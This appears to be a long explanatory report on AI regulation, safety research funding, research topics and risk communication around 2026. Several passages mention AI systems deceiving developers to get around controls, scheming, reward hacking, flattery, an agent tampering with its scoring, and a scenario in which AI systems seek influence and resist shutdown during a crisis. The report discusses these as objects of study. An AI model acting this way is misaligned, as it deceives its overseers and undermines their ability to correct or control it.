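At the end of September leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan that favoured self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Amodei, who had called for a slowdown on 12 September, stood by as the president briefed reporters. The endorsement gives some support to critics such as Natasha Lennard, who thought extinction warnings served the industry. It does not show that the warnings won the industry lighter rules, because Trump had opposed regulation long before Coxon resigned and the executives could have welcomed self-regulation without mentioning extinction.

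In the same weeks, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign dozens of AI and privacy bills. The legislature had passed them by 31 August, before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's warning could have affected only which ones Newsom signed. On 10 September he approved three bills on children's safety online, including one that requires independent audits of companion chatbots. On 30 September he signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss someone. He had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, when rogue machines were much less prominent in the news.

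One governor's signatures are a small sample, and the two versions of the bill were not identical. Other states don't yet provide a better test, because most had finished their legislative sessions before the surge. Their 2027 sessions will be the first in which legislators choose bills after months of warnings about extinction.

### Trading state laws for federal ones

A political bargain could weaken protections against present harms even if nobody stopped caring about those harms. If Congress gave the federal government power over dangerous AI models and, in exchange, overrode the states' AI laws, a worker in California might be better protected from a rogue machine but lose her protection from an automated dismissal.

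On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill in the House of Representatives, one of several roughly similar proposals that year. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

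Six days later, the White House was offering Congress a different exchange, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. It would support federal laws on children's online safety, unauthorised digital replicas of people and age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws. The laws it offered to support addressed present harms, and fear of extinction played no visible part in the offer.

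A Senate draft bill in September came closest to what the critics fear. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft, which Reuters had seen, would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. If that draft became law, legislators would have given up state protections partly to gain control over dangerous models.

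How much people would lose depends on which state laws a federal act overrides. A freeze on laws about AI development alone would mainly affect those like California's on frontier models, and could leave the state's rules for employers in place. A broader freeze could also override the chatbot and insurance laws. The demand for federal control is older than the surge. Republican senators tried to halt state AI laws through a budget bill in 2025, and the Senate rejected the idea.

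By December no such bargain seemed to have gone through. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, was still asking for a consistent national approach and expected the states to remain active in 2027. Jones (2026) says in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced AI legislation. So present harms were still on the states' agendas, and Congress could still override state laws that addressed them.

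### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt what he calls a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's four aims. People should be able to make AI do what they want and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

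The four aims don't include bias or lost jobs, but that doesn't by itself show that concern about control displaced them. International agreements are only part of a government's agenda, as Grunewald pointed out about Bletchley. In the same announcement, Burnham ordered an investigation into a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry, which he suspected criminals had carried out with AI tools, and promised to pass a cybersecurity bill. Concern about rogue machines and concern about present misuse reinforced each other, at least where both called for better security.

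### A dispute over giving power away

In late November the debate shifted from machines seizing power to people handing it over. Unnamed people told the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity would, and in many cases should, let superintelligent systems take over some decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) gives the reasoning that if driverless cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive less. By the same logic, once AI is plainly better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

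Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, cited the Book of Genesis and said God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

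Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Each company has a commercial interest in making the others look dangerous, so the dispute is poor evidence of what any of them will do.

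The dispute nonetheless brought a form of gradual disempowerment into politics. Voters can debate and refuse a formal handover, which makes it different from the kind of disempowerment Kulveit describes. A country could reject every proposed handover and still lose control as ministries and companies replaced staff with software through thousands of separate purchases.

Fear of superintelligence did not push this problem aside. Wang was responding to a mathematics breakthrough by Anthropic. Such advances had convinced insiders that superintelligence was close, which made the question of who should govern seem urgent. However, Moore was only commenting in an interview, and no bill accompanied the remark.

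### Which of the three failures the laws reach

Over-reliance is the only one of the three quiet failures that a major law names. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to remain aware of "automation bias". The No Robo Bosses Act addresses over-reliance indirectly, by banning decisions that rest solely on software. The word "solely" weakens the ban, because a manager could approve 200 automated dismissals in an afternoon without checking any of them, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough human involvement. Companion chatbot laws deal with a more personal kind of reliance, by requiring reminders to lonely or young users that they are not talking to a person.

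Legislators have mostly addressed the worst results of specification gaming. California's 2025 frontier law requires companies to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent's tampering with its own scoring system might qualify if it were dangerous enough, but GPT-4o's flattery would not. The first aim of the Manchester Compact is that AI "does what we want", which covers specification gaming in principle, but testing models against that aim would require detailed standards.

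The same California law does not cover gradual disempowerment. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and a slow loss of influence would not happen in a single incident. The Sanders and Casar bill does use the word "disempowerment", but it refers to a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. That definition covers a rogue machine but not a government that slowly stops needing its citizens.

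The states' preference for narrow laws makes this gap harder to close. IAPP's *Five Trends in the New State AI Legislative Session* describes a shift in 2026 towards separate bills on healthcare, employment, pricing and other specific uses. Such a bill needs an identifiable victim, such as a patient whose insurer refused a claim. A legislature trying to guard against gradual disempowerment might instead have to require a tax office to keep enough trained staff to run without AI. Taxpayers would pay for this every year, and if the rule worked, they would never see the harm it prevented.

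## Where money and research effort go

If fear of rogue machines takes resources from work on other AI failures, the loss should appear in funders' budgets and in what researchers publish. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI, expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

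### Funders of work on catastrophic risk

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

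Only a small part of the 2024 money may have paid for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight that year at around $12 million, or 7% of the $168 million. Transformer, a news site that gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, may have used a narrower definition. Still, the $168 million clearly doesn't measure spending on research into hostile machines.

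The first row of the table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures. The other rows use *AI safety funder bulletin*'s estimates of what other philanthropists give.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
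| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Some of these numbers are rough. The bulletin estimated Longview's total for the year by doubling what the organisation seemed to have moved in the first half. It also put Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending at $400 million, about $50 million more than the funder reports. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, runs a single programme that covers AI model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people, so part of its $250 million will go to present harms.

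AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so the best evidence is how many people they employ to work on it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large developers, and less than 1% at one of them. It also estimated that more than 500 people across the industry work on adjusting models' behaviour through their output. Much of that work makes products more useful as well as safer, so a company could reasonably count it as either safety or product development.

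### A coalition for AI's effects on society

In 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its subjects include schools, work, culture and democracy. eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution* adds that the programme's security strand covers automated decision-making, so it could pay for work on over-reliance.

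The coalition announced its first pooled grants on 12 May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes $8 million for a first group of organisations and $10 million for a later open call. The Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title also lists $3 million for AI Civics, a project on how communities can have a say in how people create and use AI. That topic is close to gradual disempowerment, although the foundations behind the project are mainly concerned with AI's effects on society today.

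Humanity AI's budget averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. But the coalition's members also make their own grants, as do universities, governments and civil rights groups. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of funders of work on present harms like the bulletin's list for AI safety. Catastrophic risk therefore has the largest single funder, but it is unclear how much more money it gets overall.

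### Britain's two grant programmes

Britain's AI Security Institute has paid for both kinds of work. Its first grant programme, opened in 2024, was about the hospitals, banks and power grids that use AI. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* explained that the institute had until then concentrated on AI models, but that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure around them. The fund was worth £8.5 million, including £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

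The second programme, the Alignment Project, began in 2025 and gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets researchers two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both are much closer to the rogue-machine scenario than anything in the earlier programme.

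The alignment round was nearly seven times the size of the first phase of systemic grants, which looks like a change of priorities, but not all of the alignment money came from the British government. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others also gave money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Without the Alignment Project, those companies would have had no obligation to support research on hospitals and power grids. A better test of diversion is whether the UK AI Security Institute spent the other £4.5 million of the systemic fund on alignment. The institute's *Grants* confirms that 20 projects won awards and that applications have closed, but it doesn't mention a second phase.

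### How to recognise diverted money

Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on work to reduce algorithmic bias, then decides that extinction matters more. If it cuts spending on bias to $4 million and spends $6 million on extinction, it has diverted $6 million. If it keeps spending $10 million on bias and adds $6 million for extinction, the added money is new, at least to the foundation. To distinguish diverted money from new money, a researcher would need the foundation's total budget, a breakdown of its grants by purpose for several years before and after the decision, and its reasons for ending any grants.

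Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that total giving rose by more than 50% that year. The bulletin puts the 2025 total at around $1 billion, so the 2024 total was at most about $667 million and the increase was at least about $333 million. AI safety, security and fieldbuilding accounted for $183 million of that increase, so spending on everything else must have risen by at least about $150 million.

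The pattern seems to have continued in 2026. Coefficient Giving says it is "significantly growing" its grants for global health and farm animal welfare. GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the world's poor, announced that Coefficient Giving had increased its commitment to $175 million for the year. Part of the growth came from other donors, who gave more than $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. That money was new to Coefficient Giving, but some of those donors may have cut their gifts to other causes to provide it, which only their own accounts would show.

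This evidence makes it unlikely that Coefficient Giving paid for AI safety by cutting its other programmes. It is less informative about funding for work on bias or over-reliance on AI, because foundations such as Ford and MacArthur are more likely to pay for that work. Grunewald found that AI ethics organisations were still winning grants in 2023, but a before-and-after record of their funders' grants would be a better test. Humanity AI needs the same check, because the $500 million the coalition announced may include grants its members would have made anyway.

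Staff time is harder to expand than a budget, and Coefficient Giving calls it the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how the funder's AI team closed an open call for proposals to free up time to look for people who could fill gaps in the field. That search takes more staff time per dollar than judging applications. This was crowding out in the strict sense, but it was between two ways of funding AI safety and took nothing from work on present harms.

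### What safety researchers study

A grant for "AI safety" may fund work that has little to do with machines that deceive people or seize power. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

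In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 on safety. Of these, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), or training models to behave as intended.

Arb Research estimated how many people worked full-time on each line of technical safety research in 2025. The table compares the three counts. Scheming means a model deliberately hiding its aims from the people who oversee it, and control research is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

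| Subject | Papers, 2020–2025 (Silva) | Papers, 2019–2026 (*How much of ML research is about AI safety*) | Full-time staff, 2025 (Arb Research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 | 30–80 on deception tests, 30–60 on scheming tests |
| Control | 2 | 9 | 5–50 |
| Failures among many agents | 19 | 45 | 10 on theory, 10–15 on tools |
| Gradual disempowerment | No category | No category | Part of a group of 5–15 |
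| Specification gaming | No category | No category | Spread across several groups |
| Over-reliance | No category | No category | No group |

Researchers publish slightly fewer conference papers on deliberate deception than on failures among many agents, but by staff estimates, several times as many people work on deception. The most likely reason is that safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, company reports and blog posts, which the conference counts leave out. The staff estimates are also rough, because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and may have counted the same person in several.

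The studies don't independently confirm each other, because their two sets of conference papers overlap and both used models from the same company, DeepSeek, with nearly identical lists of subjects. Small numbers for scheming also don't mean that few researchers worry about a takeover. One researcher may study the inside of a model in the hope of detecting scheming, while another uses the same technique to find out why the model invents court cases.

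Research on failures among many agents started late. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and found none specifically about multi-agent safety, though the companies may have kept some work private. Two years later, OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face.

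Arb Research's review lists Kulveit's paper on gradual disempowerment among the output of a group of 5 to 15 people who study whose values AI should serve. Others approach the subject through theories of how institutions and economies behave. But the review covers technical work and deliberately leaves out policy, resilience and indirect risk. It would therefore omit an economist who studies how governments would raise revenue without wages to tax, even though that is work on gradual disempowerment.

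Over-reliance is missing for a different reason. Studying it requires observing people, which few safety papers do. Of Silva's safety papers, 94% used automated measurements, while only 1.1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems already in use. Researchers can test a model's honesty automatically, but they have to observe doctors to learn whether doctors have stopped checking its advice. Even among Silva's papers on AI ethics, only about one in ten studied people, and none of the 20 ethics categories is for over-reliance. Much of the research on over-reliance appears in medical and psychology journals, so conference counts don't show how much of it exists.

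### A problem that researchers know better than the public

Specification gaming has been central to technical safety research for a decade, though pollsters hardly ask about it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others that included reward hacking among its five problems. Reward learning is one of the areas covered by *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Researchers in that area try to reduce the gap between the outcome people intend and the one they get.

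The importance of specification gaming, in which an AI system exploits a badly chosen target, is easy to miss because researchers describe the problem in many ways. In Arb Research's review, papers on reward hacking appear under training methods, the monitoring of models' written reasoning and the study of how bad behavior spreads from one task to another. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 24 lines of research that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address an AI system's reasons to resist shutdown or modification. Specifying values is a broader problem than specification gaming, but specification gaming is a direct result of it.

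Researchers can therefore study a problem that the public neglects. Worry about rogue machines may even have helped research on reward hacking. Roytburg and Miller connect it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenarios of superintelligent machines that pursue their goals by deception. Some of the researchers who took such scenarios seriously went on to study the ordinary ways a system games its target. Companies had a commercial reason to study them too, since customers don't want software that only appears to finish a job, so it is unclear from this history how much of the work depended on fear of catastrophe.

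### Two communities that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller also measured how much researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords. Only 9.5% of the papers used vocabulary from both fields, and 83.1% of co-authorships were between researchers in the same field.

To test whether this separation could be due to chance, they shuffled the authors' labels while keeping the network unchanged. Five or fewer collaborations linked about 21.5% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher in the shuffled versions, compared with 16.9% in the real network.

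Roytburg and Miller also stress how much depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two communities. But the figure was still 52.9% after the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. Their data also show less separation among established researchers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record.

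Even if safety and ethics researchers ignore each other's work, one field need not grow at the other's expense. In Silva's counts, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers over that period. The two fields' combined share grew from about 5% to about 12%, so other areas of AI research lost share. Ethics might still have grown faster if safety had not become so popular.

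### Whether careers follow catastrophe

Silva's argument about influence does not depend on ethics research shrinking. AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that would require them to add safeguards. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control but not racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's include discrimination. Companies and institutes then build tests for the listed dangers, and those tests influence which research gets funded and published. Silva found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap arises because the definitions class most work on biased language models as ethics.

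Funders can also draw researchers toward the study of rogue AI. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for talent. It also gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A graduate student choosing whether to study scheming or over-reliance will notice that scheming has more new institutes and well-paid jobs.

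Such grants can't directly explain most of the field's growth, though. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* could examine in full, only 150 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. The method misses some links, but most new papers probably come from researchers outside the group that Coefficient Giving supports. They may have sought prestige or wanted to understand the language models that had come into wide use.

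The usual reply to the critics is that the same funders, such as Britain's institute, often pay for both kinds of work. MacArthur belongs to Humanity AI and, according to Arb Research, also funds research on removing dangerous knowledge from models. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supports the group that produced Kulveit's paper on gradual disempowerment. Macroscopic funds research on cooperation between advanced AI systems, which is relevant to failures involving many agents.

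These examples show that people who fear catastrophe will fund research on less dramatic failures. They don't rule out crowding out, because a funder that supports both kinds of work could still move money from one to the other. The reply is also weaker for bias than for gradual disempowerment, because many safety funders already consider gradual disempowerment a route to catastrophe.

Nobody has published a count of researchers who moved between fairness and safety research. Roytburg and Miller's mixed authors include people who moved from fairness to scheming, people who moved the other way, and people who always did both. Their data cover six years of papers by named authors, so someone could track each author's topics year by year. If many who wrote about fairness in 2020 had stopped by 2025 and were writing about safety instead, the critics would have their first direct evidence that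 concern about catastrophe draws researchers away from present harms.

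## How risk communicators have tried to change the picture

Some communicators try to correct the popular picture of the rogue machine, and others tell different stories about how AI could fail. A few campaigners who fear catastrophe have decided to talk about jobs and children instead. Most of these efforts began without anyone testing whether they change what people think.

### Replacing malice with competence

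The Future of Life Institute's web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* disputes the film-villain picture of AI. It argues that news stories illustrated with an armed, evil-looking robot make up to three mistakes. The first is to worry about consciousness, which is irrelevant because a driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The second is to worry about malice. People don't generally hate ants, but engineers building a hydroelectric dam will flood an anthill that is in the way, and a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal might treat people similarly. The third is to assume that the machine would need a robot's body, when it could manipulate people and markets through an internet connection.

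A reader who accepts all three corrections has a picture much closer to the control problem that Huw Price describes, and so to specification gaming. But the reader still imagines a superintelligent machine with power over people, though now an indifferent one rather than a hostile one, and has learned nothing about a hospital that trusts its software too much.

The institute's own warnings also reinforce the image of the dangerous robot. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* repeats the point about ants, but it also warns that "killer robots", weapons that select and kill people without human intervention, already exist. Both messages are reasonable, but a casual reader may remember only the robots. Corrections can also go out of date. The myths page says most people who worry about superhuman AI think it is at least decades away, but by September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic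 was putting the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

The institute gives no evidence that the page changes how readers picture AI. The nearest test is an experiment by Hou and colleagues, who found that describing software as a tool instead of a thinking agent made little difference to readers' opinions. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Across both kinds of software in the study, the evidence favoured no effect on fear of losing control to AI. This doesn't show that the myths page fails, because the page openly disputes readers' beliefs, whereas participants in the experiment weren't told that the wording had been changed.

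Another result from the same experiment suggests that warnings may work against such corrections. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the humanlike expressions they used. Participants who read about catastrophic risks used more of these expressions afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor they report is about 2.7, close to a value they call weak elsewhere.

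In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) suggests that the name of the technology is part of the problem. She notes that the word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and argues that scientists who speak of thinking machines rely on their audiences' familiarity with science fiction. If she is right, communicators can't fully correct the image of AI as a villain while they keep using the term "artificial intelligence". A single reading session is a poor test of that idea, because most adults have been watching films about robots since childhood.

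### New pictures and missing stories

In *We need better AI imagery for better science communication*, Chubb and Çetin (2022) object to the white humanoid robots, glowing brains and blue backgrounds common in picture libraries. They argue that such images hide people's role in AI. Both advise Better Images of AI, a project that supplies free alternatives.

In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, a journalist who had used pictures of robots explains that AI is hard to depict, so an abstract robot looks like a safe option. Maggie Mustaklem, the Oxford researcher in the interview, asks why robots appear beside stories that have nothing to do with them, and suggests that they may confuse readers.

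The Better Images of AI project has persuaded some editors to change how they illustrate AI. According to the British research funder UKRI's public record of the project, also titled *Better Images of AI*, its library of images opened in 2021, grew to 36 and added another 30 in November 2023. *Time*, *The Independent* and *The Washington Post* have used the images. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, replaced a humanlike picture of AI after reading the project's guide. The team also reports that a Google News search for the project's name returned 261,000 results in March 2024, though such counts are rough.

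These figures show that editors will use other pictures if someone provides them, but not that readers then think differently about AI. In its workshops, the project asked people who use or make images which ones met their needs, and did not measure what readers took from them. Researchers could test this by showing readers the same article with either a robot or one of the new images, then asking what might go wrong with the technology. To illustrate over-reliance, the picture might show a doctor approving a scan without looking at it.

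Jenn Chubb also studied the stories themselves, with Reed and Cowling. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), they interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The interviewees thought positive stories were too optimistic or made AI seem magical. Negative stories showed either a superintelligence taking over or a threat to someone's livelihood and safety. One participant spoke of a "story crisis".

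The researchers conclude that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public. But they acknowledge that they asked experts for their opinions and did not study the stories or their audiences. They therefore offer an informed version of the distraction hypothesis but do not test it.

The stories that the experts said were missing would not necessarily help with the three quiet failures. Many were about how AI might help people, for example by assisting with gardening, caring for the elderly or protecting endangered species. Others concerned racism and inequality. None of the themes in the study plainly matches over-reliance or specification gaming. Chubb and colleagues suggest that everyday stories get less space because they are less sensational and so attract less attention and advertising money. If so, editors would have passed over many of them even without stories about rogue machines.

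### Stories of failure without a revolt

In March 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an online essay called "What failure looks like". He thought the usual image of a malicious AI that suddenly overpowers humanity was probably wrong, and described two other ways people could lose control.

In one of Christiano's accounts, machines become extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, for example. As such systems run more of society, the measures look good while people lose the ability to notice what is going wrong or to change course. This account combines specification gaming with what Jan Kulveit and his co-authors would call gradual disempowerment six years later. In Christiano's other account, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They cooperate while it suits them,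 then stop during a crisis, when society depends on them too heavily to switch them off. This is a rogue-machine scenario, but one in which over-reliance helps the machines succeed.

Kulveit and his co-authors gave the slow loss of human influence a memorable name, "gradual disempowerment", but people often use "disempowerment" in other senses. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar applies it to a machine that could plan a takeover. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who feared a sudden massacre and someone who feared a slow decline could both have answered 70%, so we can't tell from the survey whether anyone had a slow decline in mind.

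Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried to remove the humanlike machine from the picture altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products, and expect slow adoption to spread the largest economic and social effects over decades. They expect people and organisations to remain in charge, and controlling AI to become a growing part of human work.

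Over-reliance is important in that story. If people's main job is to supervise machines, a loss of attention or skill like the one among the Polish doctors threatens the whole arrangement. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into it. Electricity changed how people worked, but governments still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so someone who thinks of AI as another kind of electricity may have trouble imagining a government that no longer needs them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. They present the essay as a statement of a worldview and do not try to answer every objection.

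Their position had shifted somewhat by November 2026, after a year and a half of rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

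Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential and another for how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. They argue that many chief executives of AI companies accept the potential but ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people understand the obstacles but want to protect existing institutions from change. The three want people to take both seriously, and they complain that few people work on how institutions should adapt. In medicine, for instance, AI may design drugs quickly while clinical trials take years, so someone has to work out whether testing can become faster without becoming less safe.

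Some risk communicators call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes it as society's ability to keep adapting as AI spreads, and contrasts it with approaches that focus on changing the AI models. A resilient hospital might have its doctors read some scans without AI, and a resilient ministry might regularly practise working without it. Such precautions would help with over-reliance and gradual disempowerment whether or not anyone fears a rogue machine. They would also help people take over the AI's work if a machine did go rogue.

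The November essay does not measure how neglected resilience is. It also announces STABL, the founders' new research organisation, which will work on resilience, so they have an interest in calling it neglected. Britain's two grant programmes offer some support for their view, since alignment received much more money than the institutions that use AI. But many people who improve resilience, such as those who train doctors or audit public agencies, don't describe their work as a defence against AI.

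### Leading with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend that campaigners lead with harms people can picture in their own lives. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI and how to mobilise people. All four are campaigners who want catastrophic risks reduced, and they write that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so their low opinion of extinction messages can't come from indifference to extinction.

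Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why such messages might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they get one. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI keeps speeding up its own development feels unrealistic. They also remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one. Each idea comes from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

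They also compared Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but remained rare. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much further after news reports about people who had died following conversations with chatbots. The largest rise came in August 2025, after the death of a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

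This is suggestive, but people who fear extinction may search for other terms, such as the name of a scientist they saw on television. News of a particular death also gives people something specific to search for. The researchers call search data a limited guide to lasting public concern.

Their main evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length for the test, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages, so they saw each message about three times on average. In each set, they chose the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

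Messages about jobs scored best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also varied least in their scores, so the wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk scored lowest. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the mental health average. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

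According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". But the detailed results show that it ranked worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, while Trump voters and the oldest participants were the most receptive to messages about weapons.

The test ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that warnings of extinction fail. Suppose 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 50% would after reading about extinction. The extinction message could rank last even though half its readers would sign. The test also relied on people's predictions of their own behavior. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message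 about jobs could rank first in the test and yet bring few people to a protest.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 52% worried about their children becoming friends with an AI and 69% about their children becoming romantically attached to one. Only 31% of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But when ranking the world's problems, respondents put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

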